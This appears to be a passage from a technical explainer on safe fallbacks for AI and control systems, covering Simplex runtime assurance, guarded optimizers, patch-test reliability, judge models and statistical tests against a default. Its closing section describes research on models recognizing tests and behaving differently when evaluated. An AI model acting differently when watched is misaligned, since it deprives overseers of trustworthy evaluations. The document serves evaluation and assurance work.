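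The learned gates described earlier predict which output will be better. The checks in this section are mostly fixed rules that test an output, or what would happen if the system used it.

### Sorting a list safely

Suppose a program sorts lists very quickly but is too complicated to prove correct. Bubble sort, a slow textbook method, is simple enough to prove correct. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, describes how to use the fast program safely:

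1. Let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, delete or change any.
2. Go through its output once to check that the items are in order.
3. If the check fails or the program runs out of time, use bubble sort.

The final list is always correct, however bad the fast program is. Checking a list of 1,000 items takes only 999 comparisons, while bubble sort can take 499,500. If the fast program fails, the user loses only the time spent waiting for it and checking its output.

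The first step matters as much as the check, because a program that could change the items might return a thousand zeros, which are in order. The same idea works for some office tasks. When a model splits a set of accounts into files by type of expense, as in the test by Laban and colleagues, an ordinary program can check that every original entry appears in exactly one file. This guarantees that no entry is lost or altered, but not that each one is in the right file.

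### The Simplex architecture

Nobody can check in the same way whether each command to an aircraft is the best one, so Sha's Simplex architecture checks where the command would lead. An advanced controller normally runs the machine while a simple, verified controller stands by. A decision module switches to the simple controller if the advanced controller's next command could lead to a state the simple one can't recover from.

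*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the machine within the limits from then on. The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while the state is still recoverable. For example, a car heading for a wall at 20 meters per second needs 40 meters to stop if its simple controller brakes at 5 meters per second squared. At 39 meters the car hasn't hit anything, so its state is admissible, but it is no longer recoverable. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 meters between checks, so the module has to switch once the distance falls below 42 meters (or slightly earlier if the advanced controller might speed up).

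Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal control software is new and complex, but the aircraft should stay within the conditions that a second controller can handle. The second controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The fallback can also be a single maneuver. Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a preset roll and pull-up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

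### What engineers have to prove

The guarantee holds under four conditions:

- The fallback keeps the machine safe from every state in which it might take over.
- The decision module switches before the machine leaves those states, even allowing for delays and errors in its measurements and predictions.
- The fallback and the decision module both run correctly and on time in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating-system fault that crashes either one can break the guarantee.
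- The advanced controller can't corrupt or bypass them.

None of these depends on how good the advanced controller is, so its developer can retrain or replace it without a new proof. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds even if the controller is actively trying to cause harm. A worse controller only makes the system fall back more often. The paper also gives an example of how a developer could accidentally create a bypass. If the system skips the check whenever the model reports high confidence, the guarantee no longer holds, because a bad model could always report high confidence.

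The first condition is hard to prove if the fallback is complicated. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof. In a case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, the method provably prevented collisions even though the neural networks in control sometimes gave unsafe commands.

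A check is also limited by what it can observe. Suppose a command is safe in one situation and dangerous in another, but the sensors give the same readings in both. Wan and colleagues prove that a check allowing the command 90% of the time in the safe situation must also allow it at least 90% of the time in the dangerous one. The system can still be safe, but only by using commands that are safe in both situations or by falling back.

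### From simulation to a real robot

The proofs apply to a mathematical model of the machine, and the real machine may behave differently. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* with a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 meter of its path. They reversed the advanced controller's steering to see whether the decision module would switch to the fallback in time.

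When the simulated robot behaved exactly as the proof assumed, looking 0.05 seconds ahead was enough. In 4,000 runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 meters. The researchers then used a more realistic simulation, with wheel slip and noisy sensors, and after that the real robot. The table shows the largest deviation on circular paths.

| How far ahead the module looked | Realistic simulation | Real robot |
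|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

Only the longest look-ahead kept the real robot within the limit in every setup. The researchers found that look-ahead by experiment, so the robot's safety depends partly on testing as well as on the proof. Looking further ahead also makes the module switch to the fallback sooner, even when the advanced controller would have been fine. This was a small problem in practice. With a 0.6-second look-ahead and a neural network driving, the fallback took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most (not counting interruptions at the start and end of the route).

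### Guards for learned optimizers

Neural networks learn in many small steps, and the standard method, gradient descent, takes each step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A learned optimizer is a second neural network trained to choose the steps. It is often faster at first, but it can fail on unfamiliar problems or when it runs for longer than it did in training.

In *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl, 2022), the learned optimizer and gradient descent each take ten steps from the same starting point. The guard keeps whichever version has the lower loss on fresh data, then repeats the comparison from there. On images of handwritten digits, the learned optimizer alone started to diverge after about 1,000 steps, while the guarded version kept improving. With an unfamiliar kind of network and unfamiliar images, the guard used gradient descent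 from the beginning.

The researchers prove that the guarded method reaches the lowest possible loss if the loss function is smooth and bowl-shaped and the guard measures it exactly. Real networks rarely meet the first condition, and this guard only estimated the loss, using ten small batches of data. In one test, the guarded version began to diverge after about 20,000 steps. The researchers suspected that the two losses had become so close that measurement noise hid the difference. Checking with more data fixed the problem.

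The choice of default mattered too. Adam, another standard optimizer, often did better in the long run than the learned optimizer guarded by plain gradient descent. The one experiment with Adam as the fallback gave considerably better results.

A guard can also be too strict, because a good learned optimizer sometimes makes things worse for a few steps before reaching a better answer. The guard in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization* (Heaton, Chen and colleagues, 2020) allows for this. It calculates how far a standard step would move from the point that the learned optimizer proposes. Standard steps get very short near a solution, so a short step suggests that the proposed point is close to one. The guard accepts the proposal if the step is shorter than a limit based on earlier progress, and otherwise takes a standard step from the current point.

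For convex problems, which have no false minima to get stuck in, this method provably always approaches a solution, provided that one exists and the standard method meets some technical conditions. In one test on unfamiliar data, the guard kept the learned optimizer from diverging by replacing only its second, seventh and twelfth steps.

### When nobody can check the advice in time

These guards can test a proposal before committing to it. Sometimes the system has to decide before anyone can tell whether the proposal is good, and then using it can weaken the default's guarantee.

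The ski-rental problem is a standard example. Renting skis costs 1 per day, buying them costs 100, and nobody knows how many days the skier will ski. The simple rule is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. This rule never costs more than twice the cheapest choice in hindsight, and no rule can guarantee a much better result without a forecast or random choices.

*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, a corrected version of a 2018 paper) adds a forecast of the number of days. Its rule has a parameter, *t*, between 0 and 1, and a lower *t* means more trust in the forecast. If the forecast is 100 days or more, the skier buys at the start of day 100 × *t*. If it is shorter, the skier waits until day 100 / *t*. With *t* = 0.5, the skier buys on day 50 or day 200. The table compares this with the simple rule and with full trust, which means buying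 on the first day if the forecast is long and never buying if it is short.

| Forecast | Actual days | Cheapest choice | Simple rule | *t* = 0.5 | Full trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 300 | 100 | 199 | 149 | 100 |
| 20 days | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 300 days | 50 | 50 | 50 | 149 | 100 |
| 20 days | 1,000 | 100 | 199 | 299 | 1,000 |

With *t* = 0.5, the skier pays at most 1.5 times the lowest possible cost if the forecast is right and 3 times if it is wrong. The general limits are 1 + *t* and 1 + 1/*t*. Suppose the forecast is for a long season. The skier spends about 100 × *t* on rent and then 100 on skis. If the skiing lasts at least 100 days, the cheapest choice was to buy immediately for 100, so the ratio is 1 + *t*. If the skiing ends on the day of the purchase, renting throughout would have cost 100 × *t*, so the ratio is 1 + 1/*t*. Setting *t* to 0.1 lowers the first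 limit to 1.1 but raises the second to 11.

The default alone guarantees a factor of 2, so using the forecast improves the result when the forecast is right and weakens the guarantee when it is wrong. Switching to the default later can't restore its guarantee, because the skier has already spent the money. Under these limits, the average ratio is sure to be below 2 if the forecast is right more than two-thirds of the time.

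Average results can be much better than the limits suggest. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina simulated between 1 and 400 days of skiing, with random forecast errors. The rule with *t* = 0.5 beat even the best randomized rule that ignores forecasts, as long as the standard deviation of the errors was below about 200 days.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

Falling back is easy with a code patch, because the original program stays unchanged until somebody merges the patch. (It is much harder for an agent that has already cancelled a flight.) The check is the weak point, because a test suite covers only some of what a program should do, and a wrong patch can pass every test.

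*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of how researchers test patches. One study gave two now-dated models 449 bugs to fix. The models could see tests that another program had written, but not the benchmark's own tests, and they used the results of the visible tests to revise their patches.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
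| First patches that passed the visible tests | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Patches that passed the visible tests after revision | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision added 22 accepted patches for each model, but on balance only 8 of Claude's and 9 of GPT-4o's were good. Accepting all of Claude's first patches would still be better than leaving the code alone, unless a wrong patch does more than 3.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. For the patches that revision added, that limit is only about 0.6 times. Both limits assume that every wrong patch makes the program worse, but some just fail to fix the bug. However, *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) argues that a security patch that stops a known crash but breaks part of a feature is worse than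 no patch, because people will think the problem is solved.

More tests catch more mistakes. In another study that Wu and colleagues review, 68 of 877 accepted patches failed when the researchers ran all of the developers' tests instead of only some. In a third study, stricter tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed.

But stricter tests can also reject correct patches, causing needless fallback. In 53 of 500 tasks, the researchers who wrote the stricter tests had to fix or remove some because those tests required details specific to the developers' own patch. In a different experiment, a filter based on generated tests rejected four-fifths of the correct patches, and fewer than half of the patches it kept were correct.

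*SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures both kinds of error in tests that coding agents write. Wu and colleagues report that the best agent's tests distinguished the original bug from the developers' fix in 59% of tasks. Only 9% of tasks had tests that also accepted every correct patch in the sample and rejected every wrong one.

People don't always agree on which patches are right either. In one study, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. In another, researchers inspected 77 patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and couldn't decide on the other 51. No check can be perfect in such cases unless somebody first decides what the program should do.

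### Judge models and repeated attempts

Most writing has no tests, so developers often use another model to judge it. An outside rule can guarantee that the judge sees every output, but not that the judge is right. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes this distinction for a system that reviews changes to cloud infrastructure proposed by AI agents. The system's gate enforces the approval procedure, but whether a change is a good idea remains a matter of probability.

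A judge may also make the same mistakes as the model it checks. For example, a model that writes both a patch and its tests may misread the bug report the same way both times. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes the usual engineering remedy of using different kinds of algorithms or sensors so that they are less likely to fail together. So when a second model reviews a set of accounts, it is useful to also run a program that compares the entries.

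Even a fairly accurate check becomes unreliable if the model can keep trying until something passes. Wan and colleagues calculate that a check that wrongly accepts 5% of bad proposals has a 40% chance of accepting at least one if the model makes 10 attempts, and a 92% chance if it makes 50. This assumes that every proposal is bad and that the check's errors are independent.

Suppose a judge screens the edits made by the copy-editor from the first section, and approves 90% of good edits and 20% of bad ones. With one attempt per sentence, 63 good edits and 18 bad ones get through, which turns the original loss of 20 correct sentences into a gain of 45. If the editor can try up to five times on each sentence, and makes the same kind of edit, good or bad, each time, nearly all 70 good edits get through, but so do about 61 bad ones, and the gain falls below 10 sentences.

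The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts. Another is to make the check stricter as the number of attempts grows. If the check wrongly accepts at most 0.5% of bad proposals, the chance that it accepts at least one bad proposal in ten attempts is at most 5%, even if its errors are correlated. A stricter check will usually reject more good proposals too.

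## How can one test that a system does no worse than its default?

A developer can run the system and its default on the same inputs, score both outputs by the same standard, and count gains and losses separately. No finite test can prove that a system is never worse, so the developer also has to decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable. Even 1,000 inputs can be too few to tell whether a system helps or harms overall.

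### Setting up the test

1. Choose the default, the main measure and the acceptable loss before seeing any results.
2. Collect inputs that need no help, inputs that need it, and inputs that only look finished. FixedBench has all three, as fixed, unfixed and badly fixed bugs. For a copy-editor, a sentence that only looks finished could be one where somebody has corrected the spelling but left a wrong verb.
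3. Run the system and the default on every input, and score each output separately.
4. Count the inputs on which both succeed, only the default succeeds, only the system succeeds, or neither does.
5. Report the harm rate, the missed help (the share of the default's failures that the system leaves unrepaired) and the net gain. Give the same figures for always falling back and for always acting.

Suppose the copy-editor from the first section now has a gate, and the developer tests it on 1,000 new sentences, 900 of which are correct.

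| Policy | Correct sentences spoiled | Faults missed | Net change in correct sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fall back | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Always act | 90 | 30 | −20 |
| Use the gate | 15 | 45 | +40 |

The gate gives the best net result but ranks second on each of the other two measures, so a report that gave only one of those two would make a worse policy look better.

The test set can contain a larger share of faulty sentences than real text does, which makes it easier to measure how often the editor fails to fix a faulty sentence. The developer then has to recalculate the net gain using the real proportions, because the same editor can improve text in which half the sentences are faulty and still make the website, where fewer are, worse.

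Language models can also give different results when nothing about them has changed. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran the same model twice on about 25,000 questions, and 1.3% of its scores changed. If the default is a model, it is therefore worth running twice to see how much apparent harm comes from chance. Agents can vary more. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36.

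### Did the editor just have bad luck?

The ungated editor repaired 70 sentences and spoiled 90. On the other 840, the edited and original versions were both right or both wrong, so they don't favor either. If editing were as good as leaving the text unchanged, each of the 160 sentences that did differ would be equally likely to have been repaired or spoiled.

McNemar's test measures how surprising the split would be in that case. With *b* losses and *c* gains, it uses

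(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*),

which is 20² / 160, or 2.5. Chance alone would produce a value at least this high about 11% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.11. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05. So 1,000 sentences don't settle even whether the editor makes the text better or worse.

An exact calculation from the coin-flip probabilities gives 0.13. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, uses the exact version when the two models' results differ on fewer than 25 inputs. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided exact version, which tests only for losses and would give 0.07 here.

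A confidence interval is more informative. The net change is −2 points, with a 95% interval from −4.5 to +0.5. If the true loss is 2 points, a test needs about 3,100 sentences to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Larger effects can be detected with far less data. With only 200 tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues got a p-value of 0.0095 for Sonnet 4.6's 15.5-point improvement when its prompt offered abstention.

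The result also depends on the harm weight. With *w* = 2, the ungated editor scores 70 − 2 × 90 = −110, or −11 points, with an interval from about −15 to −7. An owner who considers a spoiled sentence twice as bad as a missed repair therefore already has enough evidence to reject the editor.

Comparing only the totals, 900 and 880, would treat them as if they came from different sentences. That makes little difference here, but it matters when a system changes few results. Kübler and colleagues describe two models that are each right about half the time and differ on 10% of questions. Ignoring the pairing in that case would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

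The test has been used on compressed language models, which take less computing power to run, with the original model as the default. One compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B scored differently from the original on 8.7% of questions but was no less accurate overall. Another differed on 9.0% and lost 0.79 points of accuracy, with a p-value of about 0.00002. The first version still did worse than the original on about 4% of questions, but its overall accuracy didn't fall because it did better on an equal number of others.

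Kübler and colleagues also report detecting a loss of only 0.3 points on about 20,000 questions, but that result is borderline. The lowest of their three p-values was 0.025, and a standard correction for trying three tests raises it to 0.075.

To shorten such tests, they suggest removing questions on which the model's score never changes over repeated runs. This nearly halved a 12,000-question benchmark while keeping most of the questions on which the compressed models differed. The method would be a bad way to test a copy-editor whose default is to leave the text unchanged, because it would remove the sentences that the default always gets right, which are the ones the editor can spoil.

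### When a test finds no harm

Suppose a system does no harm in 300 independent trials. If its true harm rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. One can therefore be 95% confident that the harm rate is below about 1%. The 95% upper limit after *n* clean trials is about 3/*n* (the "rule of three"). A single harm in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to tests that try to provoke harmful outputs. If 520 prompts produce no harmful outputs, the upper limit on the rate of harmful outputs is 0.57%. For 2,100 prompts, the largest set it reviews, the limit is 0.14%. A model that produced harmful output 0.1% of the time would have a 73% chance of a perfect score on a test with 313 prompts, and reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. A rate of 0.1% can still matter,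 since a copy-editor that spoiled sentences at that rate would spoil 1,000 in a million.

The limit depends on which trials one counts. If the default fails on half of the 300 inputs, the system could have done worse only on the other 150, so the limit on the harm rate on inputs where the default succeeds is about 2%.

The strength of a clean result also depends on how well the test detects harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a report that they found none. If a judge notices only half of all spoiled sentences, 300 trials with no detected harm put an upper bound of about 2% on the harm rate, not 1%.

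The trials must also be independent. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns against treating observations from one run as separate experiments. Suppose a test uses 1,000 sentences, 20 from each of 50 web pages. If results from the same page have a correlation of 0.1, the test is only as informative as one with about 345 independent sentences. The simplest remedy is to calculate one result per page and compare pages. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) provides a paired test that accounts for such clusters.

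*ANI-Gamut* (2026) combines several of these methods in a test plan for AI agents. The plan calls for a few hundred runs per setup to support a claim that damage occurs in less than 1% of runs. It replays the same faults in every setup, so that McNemar's test can be used to compare the results, and it fixes the hypotheses and analysis in advance.

### How much worse is acceptable?

One can test a system against its default with a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new drug isn't much worse than an existing one. As FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains, they first set a margin, which is a loss large enough to be unacceptable. The new drug passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of that margin. A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that a system is as good as its default, because a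 very small test would nearly always produce one.

The ungated editor's interval runs from −4.5 to +0.5 points, so it would pass with a margin of 5 points but not 2. The gated editor's interval runs from +2.4 to +5.6, so it passes with any margin and is also clearly better than the default.

A system that doesn't pass may still be acceptable. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, has three verdicts: pass if the whole interval is above the threshold, fail if the whole interval is below it, and inconclusive otherwise. With a 2-point margin, the ungated editor's result is inconclusive. The cautious response is to keep the default until there is more data, as high-confidence policy improvement does.

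Passing doesn't prove that a system is as good as the default either. The FDA guidance includes a case where a drug passes even though the trial shows it is worse than the existing one. If the ungated editor kept the same rates over 10,000 sentences, its interval would run from −2.8 to −1.2 points. It would pass with a 3-point margin despite clearly making the text worse.

The test's result therefore depends heavily on the margin, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice. It uses 2 points, and recommends a smaller margin for anyone who loses much more from a wrong action than from a review. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses 3 points, or about 16 of its 542 tasks. The smallest gain it found from moving up to a larger model was greater than this margin, at 5.2 points. It also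 checks that its verdicts would be the same with any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points.

The FDA limits the margin to the whole benefit of the existing drug, because with a larger margin a drug that does nothing could pass. The spell-checker from an earlier section repairs 15 sentences in 1,000, a gain of 1.5 points over the unchanged text. With a 2-point margin against the spell-checker, a new editor could pass and still make the text worse. With a margin of half a point, it would have to preserve at least two-thirds of the spell-checker's benefit.

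According to the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the scientifically best design compares the new treatment with both the existing one and a placebo. Giving patients a placebo is often unethical, but the developer of an AI copy-editor can test the same sentences with the new editor, the old one and no editor.

The EMA also warns that a trial that detects differences poorly makes treatments look more alike, so a worse treatment is more likely to pass. Easy inputs or a careless judge could have the same effect in a test of an AI system. A developer can check for this by damaging some of the default's outputs and testing the damaged version. If it passes, the test isn't sensitive enough.

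Systems that change fewer results need smaller tests. Suppose an editor is exactly as good as its default. To give it an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin, the test needs about 3,100 sentences if the editor changes the result on 16% of them, but about 800 if it changes the result on 4%.

### Setting the gate's threshold

A developer can also use paired results to choose how confident the system must be before it acts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, provide a rule for this. Take *n* calibration inputs that played no part in training, and let *k* be the number on which the system would do harm at a given threshold. Choose the lowest threshold for which

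(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ the cap on the harm rate.

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next input is harmful. In an invented example with 999 calibration sentences and a 2% cap, the rule would choose 0.8 from the available thresholds.

| Confidence needed to edit | Repairs | Spoiled sentences (*k*) | (*k* + 1) / 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 90 | 9.1% |
| 0.6 | 66 | 48 | 4.9% |
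| 0.8 | 58 | 19 | 2.0% |
| 0.9 | 41 | 7 | 0.8% |

The expected harm rate on a new sentence is then at most 2%, however unreliable the model's confidence is. The guarantee has three main assumptions:

- The calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. This holds if they are independent draws from the same source.
- The loss on any one input has an upper limit. Here it is 1.
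- Raising the threshold never increases the loss on any input, and the strictest setting meets the cap.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets as well as new inputs, so the error rate at a particular threshold can still exceed the cap. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their rule on a program that outlines growths in images of the gut, with a 10% cap on the share of each growth that it missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results followed a bell curve, the missed share exceeded the cap in about 45% of the splits, though usually by only about a point.

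A developer who needs assurance about a particular threshold should therefore test it on new inputs. The gated editor spoiled 15 of 1,000 new sentences, or 1.5%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 2.3%, so the test doesn't establish that the true harm rate is below 2%.

Straitouri and colleagues used this rule to limit the harm from shortlists. Their thresholds were often stricter than necessary, but less so with larger calibration sets. (Conformal policy learning, described earlier, deals with cases where nobody can observe the harm directly.)

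The assumption that raising the threshold never increases the loss holds for harm with a simple gate, because falling back can't do worse than the default. It fails for net loss, since a stricter threshold may block more repairs than mistakes. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the actual loss can then be far above the cap. They restore the guarantee by replacing each input's loss at a given threshold with its highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one, but this can make the gate much too cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a guarantee can also hold without the assumption if the method is stable, meaning roughly that one extra data point changes little.

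### Changed inputs, weak defaults and repeated tuning

A passing result applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose a developer sets a gate's threshold on learners' essays, where half the sentences are correct, and the harm rate is exactly 2%. The conditional harm rate, measured only on correct sentences, is then 4%. On website text, where 90% of sentences are correct, the same conditional rate would produce a harm rate of 3.6%, above a 2% cap. Angelopoulos and colleagues have extended their method to shifts in the inputs, but the developer still has to notice the shift. One way is to keep scoring both the system and the default on a random sample of real inputs.

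A weak default can make almost any system look good, as the website's older program did for the copy-editor. Krishnamachari recommends comparing a system with the strongest reasonable alternative and reporting the conditions in which the system doesn't help. Another useful check is whether the default performs as well as it normally does, as the EMA expects of the existing treatment in a drug trial. That check would have raised doubts about Llama-3.1-8B's large gain from revision, because its first answers were unusually poor.

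Repeated tuning on the same test set can produce a pass by luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a system, each just bad enough to be unacceptable. If each has a 2.5% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Results on the same test set are usually correlated, which lowers that figure but doesn't remove the problem.

The best remedy is to keep a separate test set and use it once, on the final version. If several versions need testing, the developer can correct the p-values for the number of tests, which can change whether a result counts as significant. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* reports corrected p-values for a compressed format at three model sizes. One was below 0.001, but the other two were 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

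### Judges who reward effort, and harms that add up

A judge may prefer an edited text because somebody has visibly worked on it. Suppose the ungated editor also rephrases 100 correct sentences without harming them, and a judge counts half of these as improvements. These 50 false gains turn a net loss of 20 sentences into an apparent net gain of 30.

There is little direct evidence of this bias in tests against a default, but Gloaguen and colleagues ran into a related problem. When they used GPT-5.4 to label what coding agents had done, they left out the agents' written reasoning because it had misled the judge. Where a program has tests, using them instead of a judge avoids the problem. Otherwise, the judge can score each version separately without knowing which is which, so that a sentence that was already correct can't count as a gain. A developer can also show the judge two identical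 texts, label one as edited, and see how often the judge prefers it.

Small harms can add up when a system acts many times on the same material. If each edit has a 1% chance of doing harm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harm is 18% after 20 edits and 63% after 100. So 300 clean trials of single edits are weak evidence that a long editing job is safe. In the study by Laban and colleagues, documents lost far more over 20 edits than over the first two. For code, Gloaguen and colleagues argue that needless edits gradually make a project harder to maintain, but they didn't measure this. The remedy is to test whole jobs of realistic length and count each job as one trial.

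Losses can also build up from one version of a system to the next. If each new version passes as long as it is less than 2 points worse than the previous one, the fifth could be nearly 10 points worse than the original. To prevent this, the developer should include the original default as a comparison in every test.

### Models that recognize a test

A model might make fewer needless edits when it detects that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use the internal states of six models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. It scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

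It is less clear how much this changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews recent experiments with mixed results. In one, strengthening or weakening models' awareness of being tested changed their safety-related behavior, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing statements of this awareness in open-weight models' reasoning had little or no effect on their answers. Neither result shows whether models edit more carefully during tests.

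According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the test.

Searching a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes a test isn't enough. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such signs only very rarely, but notes that a model may recognize a test without writing that it has. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, which most customers don't have.

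A more widely available remedy is for the developer to run the system on real inputs as they arrive, give users only the default's output, and score both outputs. The system can't harm anyone during such a trial, and it gets the same inputs as in normal use. This works for text and code patches, but not for an agent whose actions take effect immediately.
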